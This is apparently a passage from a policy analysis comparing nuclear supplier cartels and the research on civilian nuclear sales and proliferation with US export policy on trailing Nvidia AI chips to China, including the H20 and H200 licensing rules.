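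Gheorghe argues that great powers can stop this by forming a cartel that makes all sellers follow the same rules. Such a cartel is easiest to run when one power dominates and hardest when several are bitter rivals. The theory therefore predicts that weapons would spread quickly in the early Cold War, more slowly once the superpowers began cooperating, and hardly at all after the Soviet collapse. To test this, Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons did so by 1974, two did between 1975 and 1990, and one has since.

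The dates fit, but the mid-1970s brought other changes besides the Nuclear Suppliers Group. More countries were joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Congress was passing the sanctions laws that Miller credits with deterring new programmes. Gheorghe counts South Korea as a success for the cartel, yet Seoul cancelled its French plant under heavy pressure from the United States, its main ally, in the same month that the group adopted its guidelines. Romania gave up its nuclear ambitions only after a revolution overthrew Ceaușescu.

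Cartel members did not always follow the spirit of the rules. In 1978 a French company sold Romania hot cells at a lower price and with lighter inspections than an American firm was offering, and by 1985 Romanian scientists had used them to separate some plutonium. West Germany exempted Brazil's contract from its export ban, although Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* presents Brazil as a latecomer blocked by supplier discipline. The cartel probably made sensitive technology much harder to buy but was not the only cause of the slowdown.

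*Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) examines an earlier, more political competition. It argues that Soviet propaganda shamed the United States into sharing nuclear technology in the 1950s, because Washington wanted to keep its allies loyal and win new ones. The Soviet Union then tried to outdo the United States with its own sharing programme. Once both were sharing the technology, they had a common interest in limiting the risk this posed to their dominance, and they worked together to create the IAEA.

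Gheorghe argues instead that countries such as Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden were already creating a nuclear market, and that the superpowers started selling to control it. In February 1955 the National Security Council worried about the Soviets pulling ahead, which fits Colgan and Miller's account better. But in both accounts, rivals who had undercut each other later cooperated to restrain everyone else.

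Gheorghe expects such cooperation to weaken as China and Russia challenge the United States. Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, notes that this part of the theory could not be tested because the nuclear age has not yet included a period with several comparable great powers. Gheorghe also wrote in 2019 that Washington might relax its demands on Saudi Arabia for fear of losing the sale to China or Russia. That prediction has held up so far, as the July 2026 agreement left open the possibility of Saudi enrichment.

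### Rosatom's packages

The United States dominated reactor exports in the 1960s, but Moscow caught up and overtook it after the Cold War (Volpe, 2022, *The Rise of the Autocratic Nuclear Marketplace*). Rosatom is now the leading exporter. *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance* (Helmeci and Goldman, 2025) credits Russian firms with 23 of 31 reactors between 2009 and 2018. That figure must count only exports, since China was building dozens of its own reactors. The paper also lists 25 Russian-designed reactors due to start supplying power before 2030, more than half of them in India, Bangladesh, Egypt, Turkey and Slovakia.

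Rosatom can build a reactor, lend the buyer most of the money, train the staff, supply the fuel and take it back after use. Russia is lending Bangladesh about 90 percent of the $12.65 billion cost of two reactors, and Egypt $25 billion for four. *Russia's Nuclear Energy Exports* (Schepers 2019) reports that the loan to Bangladesh equalled about half of the country's outstanding foreign debt. American companies have to find private or government finance for each sale, and their customers arrange the fuel separately.

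A supplier's offer to take back spent fuel can decide a sale. *Fully Fueled* (Price and Ahn, 2025) quotes a former Bangladeshi ambassador to Moscow as saying, "We chose Russia because they will take back the spent fuel." Under the usual terms, Russia reprocesses the fuel, keeps the plutonium and returns the radioactive waste to the buyer. A promise to return fuel can go unfulfilled for years, as Bushehr shows, but the buyer chooses its supplier long before any spent fuel has to be moved.

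This package gives Russia leverage over its customers, but it also ties up a great deal of Russian money. Rosatom owns the Akkuyu plant in Turkey and expects to recover its investment by selling electricity, so it would lose that income if it stopped supplying fuel. A borrower such as Bangladesh could respond to a cutoff by refusing to repay the loan.

Russia's rise as a supplier has weakened American conditions, but Russian sales also carry conditions. Schepers finds that Russian agreements follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, including the tighter rules on enrichment and reprocessing that the group adopted in 2011. Price and Ahn point out that these agreements don't require buyers to give up the right to enrich. A government that dislikes the terms the Emirates accepted can therefore get reactors from Russia and keep that right.

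### America as a customer

Russia had 36 percent of the enrichment market in 2017, and Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* puts its share at about 40 percent. Some of its best customers were American. In 1993 Washington agreed to buy, over 20 years, uranium taken from dismantled Soviet weapons and diluted for use in power stations. This kept weapons material out of circulation, but it also delayed the replacement of America's ageing enrichment plants. The company that ran the plants closed them and went bankrupt, and American utilities kept buying from Russia. The United States once supplied nearly everyone outside the Soviet bloc, but it can now meet only about a third of its own demand.

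Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, when Russia supplied nearly 30 percent of what American utilities used. The utilities could not replace it at once, so the law allows waivers for decreasing quantities through 2027. Russia responded that November by banning sales to the United States, also with exceptions. Price and Ahn warned in March 2025 that Russia could stop deliveries before the waivers ran out. Utilities typically hold one to three years of fuel, so they would have some time to find more.

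Under the formula for losing a supplier, the loss of a seller with 40 percent of the market raises buyers' costs by 14 percent if σ, the elasticity of substitution between suppliers, is 5, and by 67 percent if it is 2. σ is lower in the short run because enrichment plants take years to build, so other suppliers can't easily fill the gap. A gradual ban can keep the increase closer to 14 percent.

### Other fuel for Russian reactors

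A utility that has enriched uranium still needs fuel assemblies that fit its reactor. The VVER, the standard Russian design, uses hexagonal assemblies, while most Western reactors use square ones.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, utilities in Bulgaria, Finland and the Czech Republic signed fuel contracts with the American company Westinghouse before the end of the year. Slovakia followed in 2023, and both Slovakia and Hungary signed with the French company Framatome in 2024. Helmeci and Goldman estimate that the shift away from Russian fuel, still under way in late 2025, would eventually cost Russia about $433 million a year in Europe, not counting Ukraine.

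The speed is misleading, because Westinghouse had begun working on VVER fuel in the 1990s. With European partners, it supplied a Finnish plant from 2001 to 2007, and it also fuelled the Czech plant at Temelin for a time. Both utilities then went back to Russian fuel. Ukraine tried the American assemblies in one reactor in 2005 and took delivery of a larger order in 2009. For most of this time the work made little commercial sense, and Westinghouse shelved one design after losing two bids in Finland. The European Union paid €2 million to revive that design in 2015 and has since put more than €30 million into two further projects.

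Framatome began developing its own VVER fuel only in 2018 and still could not make it independently in late 2025. It may therefore have to use a Russian licence and a joint factory with Rosatom's fuel subsidiary to meet its contracts, so some of its customers could formally change supplier but still depend on Russia.

China is preparing to export the Hualong One, a reactor it designed itself, and two are already running in Pakistan. Helmeci and Goldman want Western and East Asian companies to start developing compatible fuel now, because the work on VVER fuel took decades. A tested design and a small production line would be enough to give buyers an alternative supplier. Helmeci and Goldman don't propose building enough factories to supply every Chinese reactor, which would be far too expensive.

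## Whether civilian nuclear sales spread weapons capability

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied for civilian use. Canada offered the 40-megawatt reactor in 1955, and in February 1956 the United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water for it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. That was about twice what the United States had agreed to sell a year earlier.

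Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen. It slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, which India could mine and make into fuel itself. The operator can also take the fuel out early, while nearly all the plutonium in it is still of the kind that bomb designers prefer. A reactor run this way makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. At full power for 60 percent of a year, CIRUS would have made about

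40 × 365 × 0.6 × 1 ≈ 8,800 grams,

or slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. Iran's Bushehr reactor is 75 times as powerful, but it runs on foreign fuel and inspectors count the assemblies that come out. CIRUS had neither restriction.

India had promised Canada and the United States that it would use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes. Neither supplier required inspections, and the IAEA did not exist until 1957. India then built its own plant to separate the plutonium.

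India called the test a peaceful explosion. The Indian defence institute IDSA argues in a monograph that such an explosion would not have broken the agreement with Canada, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union also had programmes for peaceful explosions. But a nuclear explosive for digging a canal works in the same way as a bomb.

CIRUS's suppliers also had very little to withhold. Unlike the power station at Tarapur, CIRUS did not need imported fuel, and a reactor loses only a little of its heavy water each year. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the test, but India kept the reactor running until 2010.

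In 1985 India started up a larger research reactor of its own design, so the Canadian sale may have brought the Indian bomb forward by about a decade rather than made it possible. Even that is uncertain, because Indian engineers had learned much of what they knew from CIRUS.

### How civilian help reaches a weapons programme

India got material for a bomb from the CIRUS reactor. Miller (2017) describes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* how France got its own from reactors built partly to generate electricity. French officials chose a design that could also make weapons-grade plutonium without foreign supplies.

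Civilian programmes also train people, and much of what they learn is hard to get from documents. An enrichment centrifuge spins at about 300 metres a second, and inexperienced engineers often struggle to keep the cylinders from crashing, according to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009). Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq failed with centrifuges and several other enrichment methods before settling on one that used electromagnets. Pakistan had an easier time in the early 1980s because Chinese technicians stayed until its enrichment plant was fully working. China was helping Pakistan get a bomb, but a civilian contract for an enrichment plant would pass on many of the same skills.

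Equipment sales can also spread weapons capability, since a buyer can use a civilian plant for military work or copy it in secret. A buyer with a power programme also has a peaceful reason to own such a plant. South Africa justified its enrichment plant as part of its energy programme and later used it to enrich uranium for weapons. India and Pakistan justified their own fuel-making plants in the same way.

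Some scholars add that a nuclear industry may lobby for a bomb because a weapons programme would bring it money and prestige. But the industry can also lobby against one, as it did in Japan after North Korea's 2006 test, when nuclear officials opposed even considering a Japanese bomb because they feared it would endanger their plans to reprocess used fuel.

### What the statistical studies found

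Evidence beyond India comes from *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), which draws on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann concluded that even training scientists or supplying a power reactor raises the risk.

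Fuhrmann extended the argument in a 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*. Its cases include American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979, Soviet help to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative. The suppliers wanted closer allies, weaker adversaries or better access to oil, and thought they could get these without harming their own security. Another danger is that the knowledge a country gains can outlast the government that bought the help. In Iran, the Shah's successors started the weapons programme during the war with Iraq in the 1980s.

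Kroenig counted only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with designing or building a bomb, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Twelve countries received such help between 1945 and 2000, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000. That is 25 percent, compared with about 4 percent of the other countries in the data (six of roughly 144).

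Recipients differ from other countries in many ways, so Kroenig adjusted for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and trade. After these adjustments, a country that had received sensitive help was about eight times as likely to get a bomb in a given year as a similar country that had not. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, recipients were about four times as likely to get one. The result holds if any one of the three recipients that got a bomb is left out, but not if two are. Kroenig also found that countries that had received help building research or power reactors were, if anything, less likely to get a bomb.

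This conflicts directly with Fuhrmann's conclusion about reactors. In 2010 Kroenig, Christoph Bluth, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor responded to Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* in *International Security*, the journal that had published it (*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). The exchange did not settle the matter. In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow linked weapons programmes to the IAEA's own technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle.

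Miller looked at power reactors that countries had built or were building. From 1954 to 2000, countries with an operating power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25 percent for countries without one. Counting reactors under construction as well reversed the order, with 0.51 percent for countries with power programmes and 0.20 percent for those without. Most of that gap disappeared once Miller allowed for wealth and industry. The odds of starting a weapons programme were then 1.4 times as high in countries with power programmes, a difference that could easily be chance. Heavy industry raised the odds about sevenfold.

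Miller also counted 28 countries that had power programmes at some time before 2010 and never pursued a bomb. Argentina was the only country with a power reactor already running when its weapons programme began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

Power programmes did not clearly help countries that were already seeking weapons, either. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that sought weapons alongside a power programme have acquired them, compared with three of the eight that had no such programme. Those three include North Korea, which briefly had power reactors under construction. If it is counted as having a power programme, the success rates become 50 percent with a programme and about 29 percent without.

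### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as help. CIRUS is the best-known example of civilian help that was used to make a bomb, but only one of the four studies counts it.

| Study | What counts as help | Outcome | Finding | Does CIRUS count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | A civilian cooperation agreement | Starting a programme, getting a bomb | Both more likely | Yes |
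| Kroenig | Fuel-making plants, weapons-grade material, bomb designs | Getting a bomb | About 8 times as likely | No, because it is a reactor |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA aid on the fuel cycle | Seeking a bomb | More likely | No, because Canada supplied it |
| Miller | A power reactor, running or under construction | Starting a programme, getting a bomb | No clear effect | No, because it made no electricity |

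Fuhrmann's measure is the broadest. More than 20 countries in the data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. If one of them later started a weapons programme, the agreement may have reflected its ambitions more than it caused them.

An invented example shows how misleading a correlation between civilian nuclear agreements and weapons programmes could be. Suppose that 20 of 200 countries want a bomb, and that half of those 20 will start a weapons programme whatever help they get. Because civilian technology might be useful later, 18 of the 20 sign cooperation agreements. Of the 180 countries that don't want a bomb, 72 sign. Of the 90 countries with agreements, 9 start weapons programmes, or 10 percent. Of the 110 without agreements, 1 does, or 0.9 percent. Countries with agreements are 11 times as likely to start a programme, even though the agreements have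 no effect.

Some governments sought civilian nuclear technology to help them build weapons. Sweden began its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s explicitly to lay the foundation for a bomb. Suppliers' choices also matter. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons decides who gets civilian help. Strategic interests matter much more, and a supplier that helps an ally in a dangerous region is helping a country with more reason than most to want a bomb.

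The bias can also make power reactors look safer than they are, because suppliers may refuse to build them in the countries they trust least, as happened with Libya. Suppliers may also require a buyer to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty first, as Gibbons found. Kroenig suggests that the treaty's bargain, civilian help in return for giving up weapons, could explain why countries that received reactors were less likely to get a bomb.

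Kroenig dealt with part of the problem by matching each recipient of sensitive nuclear help with a country of similar wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. Recipients were nearly 13 times as likely as the matched countries to get a bomb. Matching can't account for how much a government privately wants a bomb. The result for the 18 countries with weapons programmes is more convincing in that respect, because all of them were already trying to get one.

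The small number of weapons programmes limits every study. Miller's rates for 1954 to 2000 imply about four new programmes in countries that had or were building power reactors and 11 in the others. The first group's rate was 2.5 times as high, but the rough 95 percent range for that ratio is 0.8 to 8. The raw figures are therefore consistent with anything from a slight reduction in risk to a several-fold increase. Leaving out Iran alone, where work on the reactor had stopped when the weapons programme began, made the apparent effect much weaker. Miller acknowledges that the data are thin but notes that most of the estimates were negative, which would be surprising if power programmes were a major cause of proliferation.

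### How a power programme can hold a government back

Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also raises the political obstacles to getting one, because foreign governments watch the programme closely and can threaten to cut off its supplies.

Sweden's plan failed partly for this reason. By the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, and using them to make weapons plutonium would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Sweden also had no reprocessing plant, and its power programme was too small to justify one commercially. The United States was keeping enriched uranium cheap to draw countries towards light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and need enriched fuel. By 1963 Swedish officials had decided that light-water reactors made more financial sense. Choosing them meant buying American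 fuel and accepting American inspections. Sweden had other reasons to give up the bomb, but the United States had used price to steer it away from heavy-water reactors like India's.

Fuel also seems to have mattered in Taiwan, though Chiang Ching-kuo put more weight on American protection. When officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said that Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

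Miller tested whether outsiders watch power programmes more closely, using 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in about 15 percent of assessments when the country had or was building a power reactor, and in about 52 percent when it did not. They overestimated it in 48 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second, and were correct in 37 percent and 33 percent. A power reactor seems to have made analysts more suspicious but not much more accurate. Suspicion can help a supplier that wants to act early, but it can also lead to false accusations.

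The United States also sanctioned these countries more often. It had sanctions in place in 29 percent of the years in which a country with a nuclear power programme sought a bomb, compared with 9 percent when the country had no power programme. The difference remains after allowing for whether the country was an ally and for the tougher sanctions laws after 1976.

Such pressure works only if suppliers apply it and keep it up. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all got nuclear weapons while they had power programmes. Washington did not threaten France with sanctions over its bomb. It sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but later waived the sanctions because it put other interests first. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they gave up the bomb.

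### Which sales carry the most risk

The evidence is strongest against selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Kroenig found that countries receiving such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, even among those already seeking them. Such a sale also makes the buyer less dependent on the supplier. It does not make a bomb inevitable, however. Japan received French help with reprocessing from 1971 and has not built one.

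Research reactors like CIRUS are also dangerous, particularly without inspections. France supplied Israel with a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant, and Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. Case histories are better evidence on such reactors than the statistical studies, none of which isolates them. Kroenig finds that reactors are fairly safe, but he groups this kind with ordinary power stations, and Miller leaves out research reactors.

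The risk from training is harder to judge. Fuhrmann counts training as a risk, and practical experience clearly helps a weapons programme. Trained engineers still need nuclear material and a plant to work in, but a supplier cannot take the training back.

Light-water power reactors that run on imported fuel under inspection look like the safest of the major nuclear exports. Sokolski disagrees and has called them "nuclear bomb starter kits" because their used fuel contains plutonium. But very few countries have gone from such a reactor to a bomb, and the need for imported fuel gives outsiders some influence.

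This conclusion is about nuclear weapons, but a supplier may also worry about countries that could build them quickly. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without getting nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had power programmes. Miller replies that a country without weapons can't start a nuclear war. That is true, but a country with these facilities may later decide to build weapons and would need much less time to do it.

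Refusing to sell power reactors would not remove the danger either. Israel and North Korea built their weapons without a working power programme. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that whether Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s depended critically on getting a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret instead, and was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme.

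## Selling trailing chips to China: the argument and the sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a trailing chip, meaning one deliberately a generation or more behind the best the seller offers elsewhere. The administration reversed the decision three months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

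### The case for selling

The argument starts with software. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing its programs in CUDA, and its engineers' tools and fixes make CUDA more useful to everyone else. If it can't buy the chips, it has to rewrite its programs for Huawei's, which is slow at first but gets easier as more companies do it. Chinese AI products might eventually run best on Huawei's chips, which would give customers in other countries a reason to buy them too.

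Sales can also take orders away from Huawei, which needs the revenue to fund research and the production experience to make chips with fewer defects. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in July 2025 that the United States should not sell China its best chips but that it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

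Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warns that without American competition, Huawei could grow in a protected home market before selling abroad. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said in remarks prepared for House investigators on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huawei became the world's largest maker of mobile network equipment, and the United States had no comparable supplier to offer other countries.

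The last part of the argument is financial. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, Huang says exports bring revenue, taxes and jobs to the United States and spread its technology. Export revenue also helps pay for Nvidia's next chips. In May 2025, Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

This part of the argument has weakened as Nvidia has grown. The company's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*. At that rate, an extra $50 billion a year would increase data-centre revenue by about 14 percent. Nvidia already has plenty of money for research. When manufacturing capacity and memory are short, a chip made for China may also replace one for another customer.

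Some supporters add that China is less likely to attack Taiwan if it depends on chips made there. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, accepted this only "on the margin" in ChinaTalk's August 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY POD*. The host, Jordan Schneider, thought a Chinese leader deciding whether to go to war would have many bigger things to consider.

### Market share, slower progress or a later threat

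People who favour selling often combine three aims that call for different policies: keeping Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, slowing China's progress, and creating a dependence that Washington could later exploit.

To keep market share, Nvidia should sell the best chips it can, in any quantity, and Washington should promise not to interrupt the supply, because customers who fear a cutoff buy some Huawei chips as insurance. Heim said on the podcast that China's big cloud companies were already doing this because American policy kept changing.

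Slowing China's progress could mean slowing its chipmakers or its AI developers. A shipment of American chips may take an order from Huawei, a chipmaker, while helping DeepSeek, an AI developer, train a better model. Huang and Sacks worry more about Huawei, while many supporters of export controls worry more about DeepSeek.

The strength of any later threat to stop sales depends on how much China comes to need the chips. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, asked on the podcast how addicted China was willing to become and whether the United States could use that addiction later. Carrying out the threat would also end the sales, so Washington can't use its full leverage and keep the market share.

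### Who gains from each policy

Nvidia would earn billions of dollars from selling to China. After Huang met Republican senators in December 2025, one of them said Huang was not the person to ask for objective advice on China sales (Brown, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*). The federal government also gained a financial interest in these sales when it began asking for a share of the proceeds.

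Opponents of the sales have commercial interests too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Anthropic sells AI models that compete with Chinese ones, so it gains if Chinese developers have less computing power. It also needs a lot of computing power, which is easier to get when there are fewer buyers.

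In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, accuses the leading AI developers of wanting protection from competition. He argues that export controls push Chinese firms towards local suppliers, which strengthens the rival Washington fears. Huang makes the same argument, but people with no stake in Nvidia's sales also find it convincing. Many members of Congress, who have no AI models to sell, share Amodei's concern about Chinese military and intelligence use of the chips.

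### How far behind is a trailing chip?

American export rules measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

The H20 can do about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2,400. The table compares it with four other chips, using the makers' specifications for the American chips and outside estimates for Huawei's Ascend 910C.

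| Chip | Maker | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| H20 | Nvidia | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 12,800 | 3.2 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| MI325X | AMD | 20,900 | 6.0 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 36,000 | 8.0 |

The H20 has a far lower TPP than even Huawei's Ascend 910C. But Nvidia designed it to fit just inside the 2023 export controls, which did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. Bandwidth matters a lot for running a model. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, and the chip must read all of them to produce each token for a single user. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 4,000 ÷ 70, or about 57, tokens a second. The Ascend 910C can produce at most about 46.

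President Trump called the H20 obsolete in August 2025 and said China already had an equivalent. Heim disagreed, because no Chinese chip had memory as good as the H20's and the United States had banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. The H20 had also become more useful since Nvidia designed it, because newer models produce far more tokens as they reason through a problem.

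A seller can define "trailing" relative to its own best product, and a chip that trails by that measure can still be very good. Lutnick spoke of selling China the fourth-best chip. Trump suggested selling a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent, and compared this to selling other countries slightly weaker fighter jets. Half of a B200's TPP is 18,000, which is more than an H200's and well above that of anything Huawei was making.

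The alternative is to set the limit relative to the best chip the buyer can make itself. Suppose the best American chip scores 100 and doubles every two years, while the best Chinese chip scores 40 and improves by 25 percent every two years. A policy of selling two-year-old American chips would now allow a chip that scores 50, which is 25 percent better than the Chinese one. It would allow 100 against 50 in two years, and 200 against about 63 in four. A rule that always allowed chips 10 percent better than China's best would permit 44 now, 55 in two years and about 69 in four.

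If China catches up faster than this, the two-year-old American chip will eventually be worse than the Chinese one and nobody will buy it. A fixed lag can also give away too much if China's own chips improve slowly.

### Moolenaar's rolling threshold

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, proposed a limit of the second kind in a letter to Lutnick on 25 August 2025 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). American companies could sell China only chips at most marginally better than the best China could make domestically in commercial quantities. Officials would set this "rolling technical threshold" using a yearly intelligence assessment. They would compare chips by TPP, TPP relative to chip size, memory bandwidth, and the speed of the connections between chips.

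Moolenaar also wanted to hold China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's, counting both Chinese production and imports. Otherwise China could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. His plan would let Chinese customers rent American chips through the cloud up to the same technical limit, with checks on who they were and what they were running. American firms would have priority when chips were scarce.

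Under the proposal, whenever Huawei improved its chips, Nvidia could offer Chinese customers slightly better ones, so Huawei would struggle to get ahead in its own market. Chinese AI developers would gain little from any single American chip.

The cap would have left room for large sales, at least at first. Moolenaar wrote that American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips that year and that Huawei could make up to 200,000. If every chip counted equally and the cap applied to each year's supply, China could have had 1.4 million chips, including 1.2 million imports. Heim's lower estimate of about 10 million American chips would have allowed 800,000 imports. Nvidia was projected at the time to sell China about a million H20s. An H20 has only about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's earlier H100, so a cap measured in computing power would probably have allowed them all,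 and the limit on quality would have mattered more that year.

Washington's threat to cut off sales under this rule would be weak, because Chinese buyers would lose chips only slightly better than Huawei's. The threat would depend on quantity, since Huawei could not quickly have replaced a million imported chips. That leverage would shrink as Huawei's production grew, even if Nvidia's chip stayed slightly better. Chinese officials might also exaggerate what Huawei can make in order to raise the limit, which is presumably one reason Moolenaar wanted intelligence agencies to set it.

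### The H20 ban and the 15 percent deal

Nvidia sold the H20 in China throughout 2024. Biden administration officials discussed restricting it but ran out of time. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted it by sending Nvidia a letter, which is much faster than writing a new rule.

The administration announced in July that it would let the sales resume. In August Trump said that he had asked Huang for 20 percent of the revenue and that they had settled on 15. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so critics questioned whether the arrangement was legal. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, after Beijing had discouraged companies from buying them.

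### The H200 rule

Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25 percent of the sales revenue. The H200 has between six and seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse licences for such chips, but they would now judge each application separately if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The main TPP limit in the 2023 controls had been 4,800. The new limit is just above the TPP of AMD's MI325X, so officials seem to have set it to include existing products.

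The seller must certify that there is enough supply for American customers, and can ship China no more than half the volume of each product that it ships to customers in the United States. Unlike Moolenaar's cap, this one applies to each product and does not depend on how much computing power China has. If American customers bought a million H200s, for example, Chinese customers could buy 500,000. Those would have over three times the processing performance of a million H20s, and about three times that of the 200,000 Ascend chips Huawei was expected to make in 2025.

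An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export to check their performance and security. The Chinese buyer needs procedures for screening its own customers, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the rule also requires safeguards on remote access. These terms resemble some of the terms of a nuclear sale, but the rule has no equivalent of the IAEA inspectors who visit a reactor after the sale.

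TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States before sending them to China. This route lets the government collect its 25 percent as an import tariff, which avoids the problem of taxing exports. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the easier licensing policy applies only to chips exported from the United States, and officials still presume they will deny licenses for shipments from anywhere else.

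The tariff taxes sales that the government says it wants, and it works against the aim of keeping market share. Nvidia can pass the tariff on, which makes its chips more expensive compared with Huawei's, or absorb it, which leaves less money for American research.

### What Nvidia shipped

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but Nvidia had not delivered any. In July officials also approved sales to a unit of ZTE, the telecoms company that the US government had cut off from its suppliers in 2018. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

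Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this. H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent, or under $890 million, of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. Chinese import restrictions prevented it from selling all the chips it had licences for, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the first half of its financial year. In August it forecast no data-centre revenue from China, as Stan reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

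Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. If the price was around $30,000 each, which is a rough guess, that is about 80,000 chips. The tariff would have brought in up to $600 million. The chips were a useful addition for China, but the sales equalled less than 3 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the previous quarter.

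On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia after Huang's resignation the week before, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's limits on imports, the new rules on remote access that Washington had issued the day before, and the investigation of Nvidia over smuggled chips could all have contributed. Since Nvidia announced the halt and Washington had not publicly ordered it, the episode is poor evidence of how China would respond to an American cutoff.

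Kress also left the chips out of Nvidia's sales forecast. The omission is weak evidence on its own, because Nvidia had also left them out in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth. The statement that shipments had stopped is stronger evidence.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. By early December, neither the company nor the administration had announced that sales would resume. On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that American companies should be able to sell older generations of chips abroad if the government permits it. Republican Senator Katie Britt called this "totally unacceptable", according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

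Huang was more cautious in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), and did not ask for any particular sale to China. He argued that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that the United States should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. A White House spokesman said that America's most advanced chips must go to American developers. That would still allow sales of trailing chips, so the policy behind the H200 licences may have survived even though shipments have stopped.

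### What Washington asked for in return

In the nuclear disputes, the United States demanded that South Korea cancel a reprocessing plant and that India accept inspections. An equivalent demand is much harder to find in the chip sales.

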